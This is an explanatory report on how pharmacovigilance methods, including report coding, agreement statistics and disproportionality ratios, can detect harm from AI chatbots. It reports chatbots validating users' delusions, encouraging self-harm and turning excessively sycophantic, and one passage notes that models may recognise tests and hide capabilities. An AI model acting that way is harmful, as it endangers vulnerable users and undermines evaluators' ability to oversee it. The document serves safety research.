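# Combining harm reports and controlled tests to detect harm from AI chatbots

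## Harm reports, controlled tests and what drug safety does with each

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language, using a large language model to generate each reply. According to Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, hundreds of millions of people use them for health matters alone. Some users or their families say that a chatbot caused harm, for example by encouraging a delusion or drawing a suicidal person closer to self-harm. Their accounts appear in news stories, lawsuits, online forums and public incident databases. Researchers also test the same products under controlled conditions, for instance by sending messages that a deluded person might write and scoring the replies. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, has long had to combine reports from patients and doctors with trial results, and analysts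 of chatbot harm can borrow much of its method.

Suppose forty people report that a chatbot fed a delusion, and a laboratory then finds that the same chatbot endorses delusional statements in a third of its test conversations. The findings agree, but how much more an analyst learns from both than from either alone depends on what each kind of evidence can show and whether the two arose independently. For instance, if the laboratory wrote its test messages after reading the reports, the findings were more likely to agree.

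### What reports and tests can show

A spontaneous report is an account of suspected harm that someone chose to submit or publish, rather than one that investigators found by systematic follow-up. Drug regulators use the term more narrowly. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which adopts an international standard, limits the term to direct communications from health professionals or consumers that did not come from organised data collection. A drug company that searches social media in a planned way should therefore file what it finds as solicited reports. An analyst who searches forums for accounts of chatbot harm is doing much the same thing and should record that the accounts came from a search, because the choice of search terms partly determines which harms are found.

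EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) counts a report as spontaneous even when a press story, a class lawsuit or an appeal from a patients' organisation prompted it. "Spontaneous" therefore means only that the report was not collected as part of a study, and the reporter may not have formed the suspicion independently.

Regulators also distinguish an adverse event, which is any bad medical occurrence in someone who took a drug, from an adverse reaction, which someone suspects the drug caused. But under the 2025 guideline, every event in a spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction for regulatory purposes, even if the reporter took no position on the cause. So few of the reactions in a database may reflect a considered judgement about cause.

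A controlled test is an evaluation in which the investigator fixes the inputs or assigns the conditions. It may involve a model alone, as when researchers send it scripted messages, or human participants, as in a randomised trial. Because the investigator knows how many conversations or people were tested, they can calculate what share of them had bad results. They can also repeat the test with one thing changed, such as the model or the length of the conversation, to see what difference it makes.

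Harm reports are better than controlled tests for detecting harms that are rare, that take months of use to develop, or that nobody thought to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI partly because regulators can learn of a new source of risk without having listed it beforehand. The designer of a test has to choose the inputs and scoring rule in advance, so tends to find only the kinds of failure the design allows for. Reports also concern real users with something at stake.

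Harm reports have well-known defects. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace its older drug reporting system. The FDA warns that the database contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that nobody has verified the contents, that a report does not establish the cause of an event, and that the data cannot show how often events occur. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, quotes a further disclaimer on the public dashboard that the data alone cannot support comparisons of event rates between products, which is the kind of comparison many readers of chatbot reports would like to make.

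The number of reports doesn't show how many people were harmed. If a chatbot with a million users has fifty reports of delusions, it could be that fifty users developed delusions and all of them reported it, or that five thousand did and one in a hundred reported it. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines, so an analyst has no reason to assume that the count is nearly complete.

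Reports also lack a comparison group. If one person in 5,000 develops an illness each year whether or not they use chatbots, then 20,000 of 100 million chatbot users would develop it each year. Some of them would understandably suspect the chatbot.

Systematic follow-up solves part of this problem. Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatric clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025. It identified 38 cases in which chatbot use did harm, for example by strengthening a delusion, or less than 0.1% of the patients treated in that period. This figure has a denominator, but it includes all the psychiatric patients treated, whether or not they used a chatbot.

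### Why drug safety needs both

Trials supply the comparison group and the denominator that reports lack, but a trial that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it. If none of *n* participants suffers the harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". To derive it, suppose each participant independently has probability *p* of suffering the harm, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, and advises readers who meet the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, at how many patients, and for how long.

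The planners of a safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, used the rule to choose their sample size. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* states that if 1,250 patients had no liver events, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. The planners expected about 16 liver events in such a population even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size to check whether the drug might explain any excess.

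Evidence on chatbots is thinner. Most trials that Reiter found had participants pretend to be patients. The exception was a trial of a Google medical chatbot, in which 100 real patients used it to prepare for an appointment a few days later while physicians monitored the sessions. The physicians stopped none of the sessions, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected minor errors. By the rule of three, the true rate of sessions bad enough to stop could still be up to 3 in 100. Investigators would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. The same harm would affect 10,000 people among 100 million users. A study of brief sessions before an appointment also couldn't reveal much about someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months.

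Scripted tests of a model alone are cheap enough to run by the thousand, which partly solves the problem of size. If a chatbot endorses no delusion in 3,000 test conversations, the upper limit on its rate of endorsing delusions is one in 1,000 for conversations drawn from the same mix of scripts. That limit does not apply to real use, because the scripts are not a random sample of what users write.

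For these reasons Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, consider the main purpose of report analysis to be the early detection of rare, unexpected, late or long-lasting reactions that studies before marketing cannot fully reveal. They think it works best for rare, serious events that are very often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of heart rhythm. It suits delusions and suicidal crises less well because both have many causes besides chatbots, so each report is weaker evidence that a chatbot caused the harm than a report of torsade is that a drug did.

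### From a pattern in reports to a decision

Regulators call the whole procedure signal management. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) includes some steps that belong to the European committee system, such as deciding which signals the committee should discuss. The rest of the sequence would suit almost any product:

1. **Detection.** Analysts look for possible signals by reading reports, by statistics, or both. A common statistic is the reporting odds ratio, which compares the odds that a report about one product names a given harm with the same odds for comparison products.
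2. **Validation.** Reviewers go back to the reports and decide whether they contain enough evidence of a new, potentially causal association to justify more work.
3. **Assessment.** Investigators weigh all the available evidence, including laboratory and clinical studies, to determine whether there is a new risk or a change in a known one.
4. **Action.** The regulator may change the label, require further data, restrict or withdraw the product, or do nothing.

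Validation is the stage amateur analyses most often skip. EMA asks reviewers to remove duplicates and then consider, among other things, whether the timing fits, whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they restarted it, whether other causes could explain it, whether larger doses produced more of it, and whether there is a plausible mechanism. Disproportionate reporting is only one of the many factors they consider. Controlled tests may be used at this stage as evidence of mechanism, but their full role is in assessment.

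An assessment can end with a "refuted" signal, which means only that investigators cannot establish a causal association at that point in time. Each quarter the FDA publishes a list of drugs with potential signals. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a drug's appearance on the list means that an evaluation is under way, not that the agency has found the drug to carry the risk.

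Cutroneo and colleagues insist on separating three terms that correspond to stages in assessing a suspected harm. A *signal of disproportionate reporting* is a numerical finding that a product and a harm appear together in reports more often than expected. A *signal of suspected causality* is information suggesting a new, potentially causal association that someone has judged likely enough to be worth checking. FDA (2024) uses "signal" in nearly the same sense. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm in a population with its severity.

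Suppose the odds of a report naming delusions are five times as high for one chatbot as for its rivals. This is a signal of disproportionate reporting, and it becomes a signal of suspected causality only after somebody has read the reports and found them persuasive. Even then, it does not mean that users of that chatbot are five times as likely to become deluded. A few studies of established drug reactions did find a correlation between disproportionality and relative risk, but Cutroneo and colleagues describe it as weak. They also complain that a growing literature treats disproportionality results as proof of cause, as incidence figures, or as a ranking of drugs by safety, all mistakes that chatbot researchers could repeat.

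### Three claims to keep apart

The drug terms describe how strong a suspicion is. With chatbots it also matters what the suspicion is about, because reports and tests often bear on different statements:

- The **behaviour claim**: the model behaves in a certain way, for example by endorsing delusional beliefs.
- The **harm claim**: people suffer a certain harm after using it.
- The **causal claim**: the behaviour causes the harm.

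For the forty reports, the laboratory's result supports the behaviour claim, at least for the messages the laboratory sent. The reports support the harm claim if their details are accurate. The test also makes a reporter's description of what the chatbot wrote more credible, because the laboratory has seen the same model write such things, and it supplies a possible mechanism of the kind reviewers look for at validation.

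The claim that the chatbot caused the harm gains much less support. Suppose all forty reporters were already becoming psychotic when they told the chatbot about a new belief and it agreed, and that they would have become just as ill without it. The reports and the laboratory result would be the same. Evidence of cause has to come from a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, for example between similar people who used versions of the chatbot that differ in the suspect behaviour. Researchers can also triangulate, which means comparing answers to one causal question from methods whose main biases are unrelated. Combining forty reports with a scripted test is not triangulation, because the test does not measure whether the chatbot makes people ill.

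The causal claim is also narrower than "the chatbot caused the harm", because it attributes the harm to a specific behaviour. Long conversations through the night might worsen a person's condition through lost sleep, whatever the replies contained. In that case, using the product would have contributed to the harm, and the claim that the model endorses delusions might still be true, but stopping the model from endorsing them would prevent few cases.

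### Where the comparison with drugs strains

A chatbot's name covers a series of models, whereas a tablet keeps the same composition from month to month. The developer can change the model, its instructions or its safety filters without telling anyone. If a report gives only the brand and month, the analyst may be unable to tell which model the person used. A laboratory that tests the current version in June learns little directly about the version described in a January report, and a total of one year's reports may combine several different products.

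Dose is even harder to assess. Drug reviewers can compare 10 milligrams with 20. An analyst can count a chatbot user's messages or hours, but the content of the conversation probably matters at least as much, and the user writes part of it. Stopping and restarting use also provides weaker evidence than it does for a drug. A person who stops using the chatbot on entering hospital also begins treatment, sleeps more and sees other people, so recovery does not show that the chatbot caused the harm.

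People choose how much to use a chatbot and what for. Someone who is lonely, sleepless or already unwell may use it more *because* of the condition that later appears in the report. For many medicines, prescription records give investigators a diagnosis and a rough count of users. For chatbots, investigators need to know exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, such as the number of conversations about suicide. The companies hold that information, and Reiter objects that they treat it as commercially sensitive. Reporting is also less consistent than for medicines. Writing in April 2026, he found no legal duty to report harmful chatbot incidents comparable to the duties for medicines and medical devices, and he notes that most people have never heard of the websites that collect such reports.

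Drug safety and chatbot safety differ most in their tests. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while most tests of a chatbot before release measure the model's output. That makes them closer to a laboratory assay than to a trial, however many conversations they include. Studies with volunteers who act as patients are more like a trial, but Reiter doubts that the volunteers behave as they would if they were really ill.

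Unlike a drug, a chatbot may be able to detect that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This warning is about capabilities, and it is less clear how far it applies to the way a chatbot answers a distressed user. An investigator whose test finds no harm should at least check whether the test conversations were realistic enough to be mistaken for real ones.

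## Collecting and coding reports of chatbot harm

Researchers need to collect and code reports of a harm, such as delusions, before comparing them with laboratory results. The usual steps, in order, are to choose sources, write a case definition (the rule for deciding whether a report counts as an instance of the harm), record the product and the dates, remove duplicates so that each person is counted once, have two people code each report, and measure how well they agree. It is best to write the rules before reading most of the reports, because a rule written afterwards tends to fit the most memorable cases.

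### Choosing sources

Analysts get most public accounts of chatbot harm from six sources. The AI Incident Database collects news reports that members of the public submit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related news from around the world. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, stores complaints about companies. The other three are news stories themselves, lawsuits, and surveys by support groups.

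| Source | Who decides what gets in | What it tends to over-represent | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, then volunteers and editors | Newsworthy events | Model version, everyday harm |
| OECD monitor | Journalists, then the monitor's search method | Newsworthy events | Detail beyond the news story |
| FTC complaints | Users and relatives | Billing disputes, people seeking redress | Identity, any verification |
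| News stories | Journalists | Deaths, cases with a lawsuit | Psychiatric history, other explanations |
| Lawsuits | Families and their lawyers | Deaths and severe injuries | The parts of the transcript that hurt the claim |
| Support groups | Users and relatives who find the group | Long-running harm, relatives' views | People who recovered quickly or never blamed a chatbot |

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm or near harm, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm occurred. If a chatbot told someone to stop taking their medication and they ignored the advice, the event could count as an incident in the AI Incident Database but not in the OECD's database. Both databases rely on news coverage, so adding them to a news search mostly finds the same events again.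 In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an editor at the AI Incident Database says that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those.

FTC complaints include many more mundane problems than news reports do, because a complaint doesn't have to interest a journalist. For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain 93 complaints about ChatGPT from the previous year. Some concerned subscriptions that were hard to cancel, fake ChatGPT sites, or bad advice about feeding a puppy, while others described delusions and severe distress. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* drew on about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two sets probably overlap, so adding them would count some complaints twice. Neither outlet could verify the complaints,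 and a few of those FedScoop obtained were about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with xAI.

Lawsuits contain more detail than most complaints, but lawyers choose the cases and quote the passages that help them. Plaintiffs also file lawsuits in batches. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* (2025) describes seven filed against OpenAI in California in one week of November. An analyst who dated harms by when the lawsuits were filed would see a jump that week, even if the harms occurred months apart.

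### Writing the case definition

"AI psychosis" is a popular label without agreed diagnostic criteria. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (*An Echo Chamber of One*, 2026) prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because it does not assert a cause. Other researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" because the reported cases seldom involve hallucinations or disordered speech. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that criteria agreed by clinicians would unify research on how common the problem is. They list themes that recur in reported cases, such as the belief that an AI is conscious or god-like, but warn that these are not diagnostic criteria. An analyst who used them as criteria would select cases that fit the themes and miss delusions about anything else.

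Until clinicians agree on criteria, each analyst has to write a definition. For delusions, it might require that a report describe:

- a particular person who was using a chatbot;
- a specific belief that is false or highly implausible, with some sign that the person held it firmly despite contrary evidence;
- the belief starting or growing stronger during the period of use.

A report that describes the belief but not how firmly the person held it could count as a possible case.

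This definition does not require the chatbot to have endorsed the belief. If it did, every case would include endorsement, and the reports could provide no evidence about how often it happens. The definition also leaves out cause, which a coder cannot judge from a few paragraphs.

The complaints Gizmodo printed show that even a simple definition can be hard to apply. A user in Virginia reported going without sleep for over 24 hours after ChatGPT's stories led them to believe that assassins were hunting them. This fits the definition well. A user in Florida was distressed to realise that an intense spiritual relationship with ChatGPT had been artificial, which is a harm but perhaps not a delusion. A user in North Carolina accused the company of stealing their "soulprint". A clinician might suspect a delusion, but the user does not report one, so the definition needs to specify whether coders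 may infer it.

In one of the complaints in FedScoop's set, a user blamed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o for uncontrollable shaking and being unable to eat. They had been using the model with their psychiatrist's knowledge. Harm from losing a chatbot needs its own code, because a total that combined it with harm from using one would be hard to interpret.

### Recording the product and the dates

Coders should copy what the writer of a report says about the product into one field and put their own inference in another. One unusually precise complaint to the FTC described 71 exchanges over about 57 minutes on April 11, 2025, with a model the writer called GPT-4-turbo. But *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model that month, so the writer may have named the wrong one. The writer also presents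 the statement as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT drafted at least part of it. Coders should flag such passages, because what looks like a witness's description of the chatbot's behaviour may be text the chatbot generated.

An analyst needs at least two dates for each report. The date the harm began helps identify which model version the person was using, and the date of the report shows what publicity the reporter might already have seen. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template also includes an end date but does not define it, so one company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. They describe handling doubtful dates by marking each one as known, estimated or unknown.

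Another field should record whether the report describes a real user's experience or a deliberate test. When an update made ChatGPT overly flattering in April 2025, many people posted examples online. Dai and colleagues found that some of them had prompted the alarming replies on purpose. Such posts are informal tests and should not count as reports of harm.

### Removing duplicates

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for stories that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. Of 214 articles, 71 met their criteria, and these described only 36 cases. Two coders read every article and gave all the articles about one case a shared identifier. Grouping articles this way is better than deleting the extras, because one story may include an age or a date that another leaves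 out.

However, most of their results are counts of articles rather than cases. The abstract gives suicide deaths as 35 of 61 "cases" with complete severity coding, though they found only 36 cases in total. Such a count can mislead. If ten suicides received four articles each and 26 non-fatal cases received one each, suicides would make up 61% of the articles (40 of 66) but only 28% of the cases (10 of 36). Chung and colleagues published their dataset, so another team could recount the outcomes by case.

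Merging duplicates would not remove the severity bias, because journalists seldom write about people who struggle briefly and recover. Chung and colleagues think litigation adds to the bias by giving reporters documents and named people. At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit. The evidence in the articles was also weak. Only one relied mainly on police or medical documentation, more than half did not report the person's psychiatric history, and just four mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

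Duplicates also occur across sources. The same death could produce a lawsuit, a dozen news stories, an entry in the AI Incident Database and a relative's response to a support group's survey. An analyst can look for reports that match in age, place, product, date and outcome, but privacy protections may remove these details. Where matching is impossible, analysing each source separately is safer than adding the totals.

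Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether repeated failures of one system count as one incident or many. For harm to users, it is most useful to count each person's episode as one case. If a faulty update harms a thousand people, that makes a thousand cases, even if an incident database has a single entry for the update.

### Having two people code each report

The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, started with 237 responses, 137 from people describing harm to themselves and 100 from relatives, partners, friends and others. They discarded duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts, 185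 in total. This removed 31% of the first-hand responses but only 10% of the second-hand ones, so second-hand accounts make up a larger share of the final sample than of the original responses.

Pairs of clinicians then coded each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. The distinction between the last two matters in free-text accounts because someone who does not mention losing a job may still have lost one. The coders found delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, 35 involved persecutory beliefs, and 50 (49.0%) described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. People had used ChatGPT in 126 of the 185 cases (68.1%), which Morrin and colleagues suggest may simply reflect its market share.

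Coders recorded social isolation in 105 reports, a relationship breakdown in 61, hospital admission in 39 and job loss in 31. Four reports from relatives or friends described a death by suicide. That is about 2% of the reports, compared with 57% of the news articles whose severity Chung and colleagues could code. Neither figure estimates the risk to users, because everyone who filled in the form was reporting harm. The researchers could not verify any diagnosis. The head of the support group is a co-author, and two of the researchers have had OpenAI funding for unrelated work, but staff at King's College London did the coding independently of both organisations.

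The clinicians gave the same code for delusions in 70.8% of reports. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually also calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For delusions, kappa was 0.52, roughly halfway between the two, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 39% of reports by chance. Morrin and colleagues call this kappa moderate and note that brief accounts often did not reveal how strongly people held their beliefs.

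Percentage agreement alone can be misleading for rare events. The coders agreed on harm to others in 93.5% of reports, yet kappa was 0.27. Almost none of the reports described harm to others, so the coders could have agreed nearly as often without reading them closely. Kappa was 1.00 for death by suicide, which is much easier to recognise in a written account. Kappa was 0.35 for whether the person had developed a new mental illness, so the study's figure of 44.9% for that item deserves little weight.

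When two coders disagreed, a third clinician made the final decision. They disagreed about the delusion code on 29.2% of reports, so one person settled it for about 54 of them. Some of these decisions may have been between "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent", which would not affect the total, but a different adjudicator might well have reached a total other than 102. An analyst can show how much this matters by publishing two totals, one for definite cases and one that includes possible cases. It also helps if coders practise on a small batch, discuss their disagreements and tighten the definition before they code the rest.

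A high kappa would show only that the coders agreed with each other. Two clinicians can agree that a report describes a delusion and both be wrong, for example if the belief was true or if the relative who wrote the report exaggerated it.

### How the form affects the answers

The Human Line Project used different forms for first-hand and second-hand accounts. The second-hand form asked whether the person described had said the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, and whether they had withdrawn from real-world relationships. It had tick-boxes for harms including delusions and hospitalisation, but did not ask about past diagnoses. The results closely reflect some of these choices.

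| Feature coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | Did the second-hand form ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Yes |
| Belief in AI consciousness | 16.8% | 45.6% | Yes |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | Tick-box |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | Tick-box |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% | No |
| Past psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | No |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | No |

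Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the reports with delusions, at 47 of 102. This count may overstate how typical the belief is, because relatives had to answer a question about it but had no such question about religious or scientific ideas. The question probably explains part of the gap between first-hand and second-hand reports. It cannot explain all of it, because grandiose beliefs were also more than twice as common in second-hand reports, although the form never mentioned them. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it as one, and that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases.

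Overall, 32.4% of reports mentioned a previous mental illness, but this figure is misleadingly low because it includes 90 reports from a form that did not ask about it. The first-hand figure of 54.7% is more informative about the people who responded. The lower figure is therefore not good evidence that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

The second-hand form also named four products: ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI. Respondents had to type in any other, such as Claude or Gemini. This may have made the listed products slightly easier to report, though it probably had little effect on ChatGPT's large lead. More seriously, the form had no field for the model version. It provided a single free-text box for when the harm happened, and fewer than half of all the reports in the study gave an onset date.

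The last row of the table probably reflects what relatives can see. A wife may know that her husband stopped sleeping without having read his conversations. Second-hand accounts are therefore better evidence about outcomes than about what the chatbot wrote. Analysts comparing reports with tests of model behaviour should look first at reports that include a transcript.

### A reporting system designed for analysis

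Many of these defects arise because analysts use records collected for another purpose. Dai and colleagues propose a purpose-built alternative called aggregated individual reporting. It covers one product, such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone affected by that product report a specific experience at any time. An administrator combines the reports as they accumulate to find patterns in how the product behaves. Certain patterns lead to action. For example, if many reports showed that a new model was dangerously sycophantic (excessively agreeable), the developer could go back to the old one.

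The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System is an existing model for this. Officials look for events that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. In 2021 doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns across the complaints. They think AI incident databases have a similar weakness, because the entries are separate news events about many different systems and an analyst can do little more than tabulate them.

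If a developer collected the reports, it could attach the transcript and exact model version to each one and supply the number of relevant conversations, which no public form can collect. But it could also ignore or conceal what it found. A charity or government agency would be more independent, but it would know little beyond what people chose to submit and could not change the product. Independent projects also tend to run out of money.

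Better reporting forms would help more with missing chatbot versions and dates than with selection bias. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that many people might never hear of a public reporting system, that others might try to manipulate it, and that the reports would be one-sided. In June 2026, they knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines in Article 73 as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A suicide to which a chatbot contributed might qualify, but a near miss or a delusion that ended a marriage without requiring medical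 care probably would not. The European Commission has separate reporting templates for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a chatbot company's duties depend on how the Act classifies its product.

California's SB 53 is aimed at different dangers. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

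- death or injury resulting from the theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (its learned parameters);
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A user's delusion or suicide after months of conversation does not clearly fit any of the categories in California's definition. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition, so it has the same gap. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers will have 72 hours to report.

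These laws require companies to report harm, but not doctors or families, who are often the first to suspect it. Newer state laws may require more. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. An analyst should check whether any of these laws apply to the product and require reports of harm to users. If no law requires such reports, the absence of official reports about a chatbot is very weak evidence that it is safe.

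## Calculating whether a harm is reported disproportionately

Once coders have sorted the reports, an analyst can count how many mention delusions for each chatbot. One chatbot's count means little on its own, because a popular product attracts more reports of every kind. Measures of disproportionality therefore compare the share of one chatbot's reports that mention delusions with the share for its rivals. An analyst can calculate these measures without knowing how many people use each product, which makes them attractive for studying chatbots but also limits what they can show.

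### The two-by-two table

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented data | Reports naming delusions | Reports naming only other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | *a* = 40 | *b* = 160 | 200 |
| Comparison products | *c* = 30 | *d* = 370 | 400 |
| Total | 70 | 530 | 600 |

Each report belongs in one cell. A complaint that mentions both a delusion and a billing dispute counts once, under delusions.

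The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds that a report about X names delusions by the same odds for the comparison products:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = (40/160) / (30/370) = 3.08

Analysts calculate the 95% confidence interval on a logarithmic scale:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

Here the square root is 0.259 and the interval runs from 1.85 to 5.13. The two delusion cells contribute 87% of the sum under the root, so collecting hundreds more billing complaints would barely narrow the interval.

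The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) uses shares instead of odds. Delusions appear in 20% of the reports about X and 7.5% of the others, so the PRR is 2.67. The PRR and ROR are nearly equal when a harm makes up a small share of reports, but the ROR is further from 1 than the PRR when the share is larger.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if product and harm were unrelated. X accounts for a third of all 600 reports, so it should attract a third of the 70 delusion reports, or 23.3. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

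IC = log₂(40/23.3) = 0.78

An IC of 0 means that the count is as expected, and an IC of 1 means that it is twice as high.

This version of the IC works poorly for chatbots when one product dominates the reports. The expected count includes the product's own reports, so the ratio of observed to expected cannot exceed one divided by the product's share of the database. The ROR has no such limit. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts the Human Line Project collected. If ChatGPT had that share of a database, its observed-to-expected ratio for any harm could not exceed 1.47, an IC of 0.56, even if every report of the harm concerned ChatGPT.

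Cutroneo and colleagues list the usual thresholds for a signal of disproportionate reporting. The ROR's lower confidence limit must exceed 1, with at least three reports of the pair, or five in some studies. A common rule for the PRR requires a value of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Product X passes both tests, with a chi-square of 19.0. Cutroneo and colleagues treat 500 reports as the lower end of a small database, and most public collections of chatbot harm are smaller.

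### Small counts and shrinkage

Minimum counts are necessary because a ratio based on one or two reports can be very large. Suppose a little-used chatbot has four reports, two of which mention delusions. Its ROR against the same comparison products is 12.3, four times that of X, with an interval from 1.7 to 91. The lower limit exceeds 1, so without a minimum count the analyst would report a signal based on two reports. The formula for the interval is unreliable for such small cells, and the interval cannot be calculated if one of them is zero.

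Bayesian shrinkage deals with the problem more gradually by pulling estimates from scanty data towards "no association". R Documentation's *Information component*, a manual page for a drug-safety package in the statistical language R, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

This lowers the IC only from 0.78 to 0.76 for product X, but from 2.66 to 1.61 for the little-used chatbot, which had two reports against 0.32 expected.

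The added halves come from a prior assumption about the true ratio of reports to expectation. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives this prior as a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, which has a mean of 1. The analyst starts as if they had already seen half a report where they expected half. After the data arrive, the ratio has a gamma distribution with parameters (observed + 0.5) and (expected + 0.5), and its 2.5% and 97.5% points give a 95% credibility interval. For X, the interval for the IC is about 0.28 to 1.18, which is a signal because it is entirely above 0. For the little-used chatbot, the interval is about −0.97 to 2.97, which is not a signal because it includes 0.

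With this amount of shrinkage, one or two reports cannot produce a signal. The R manual gives the minimum as more than three reports, but its formula allows a signal from three if the expected count is below about 0.34. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) found such a signal in the World Health Organization's drug database, from three reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, with the psoriasis drug efalizumab, where 0.1 were expected.

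Shrinkage protects against chance but not against bias. Forty reports prompted by the same television programme would pass every test above.

### What the ratio measures

The number of reports an analyst should expect in any cell of the table is a product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure (relevant use). *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* links reports to exposure in a similar way for medicines. It assumes that nobody reports an episode twice and that every report describes something that really happened, so duplicates and mistaken diagnoses violate its assumptions.

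In the table below, *E* is exposure, *h* is the rate of delusions and *k* is the rate of other harms. A delusion produces a report with probability *r*, and any other harm does so with probability *s*. Subscript 1 refers to product X, and subscript 2 refers to the comparison products.

| Expected reports | Delusions | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Product X | *E*₁ × *h*₁ × *r*₁ | *E*₁ × *k*₁ × *s*₁ |
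| Comparison products | *E*₂ × *h*₂ × *r*₂ | *E*₂ × *k*₂ × *s*₂ |

Putting these into the formula for the ROR gives:

ROR = [(*h*₁/*h*₂) / (*k*₁/*k*₂)] × [(*r*₁/*r*₂) / (*s*₁/*s*₂)]

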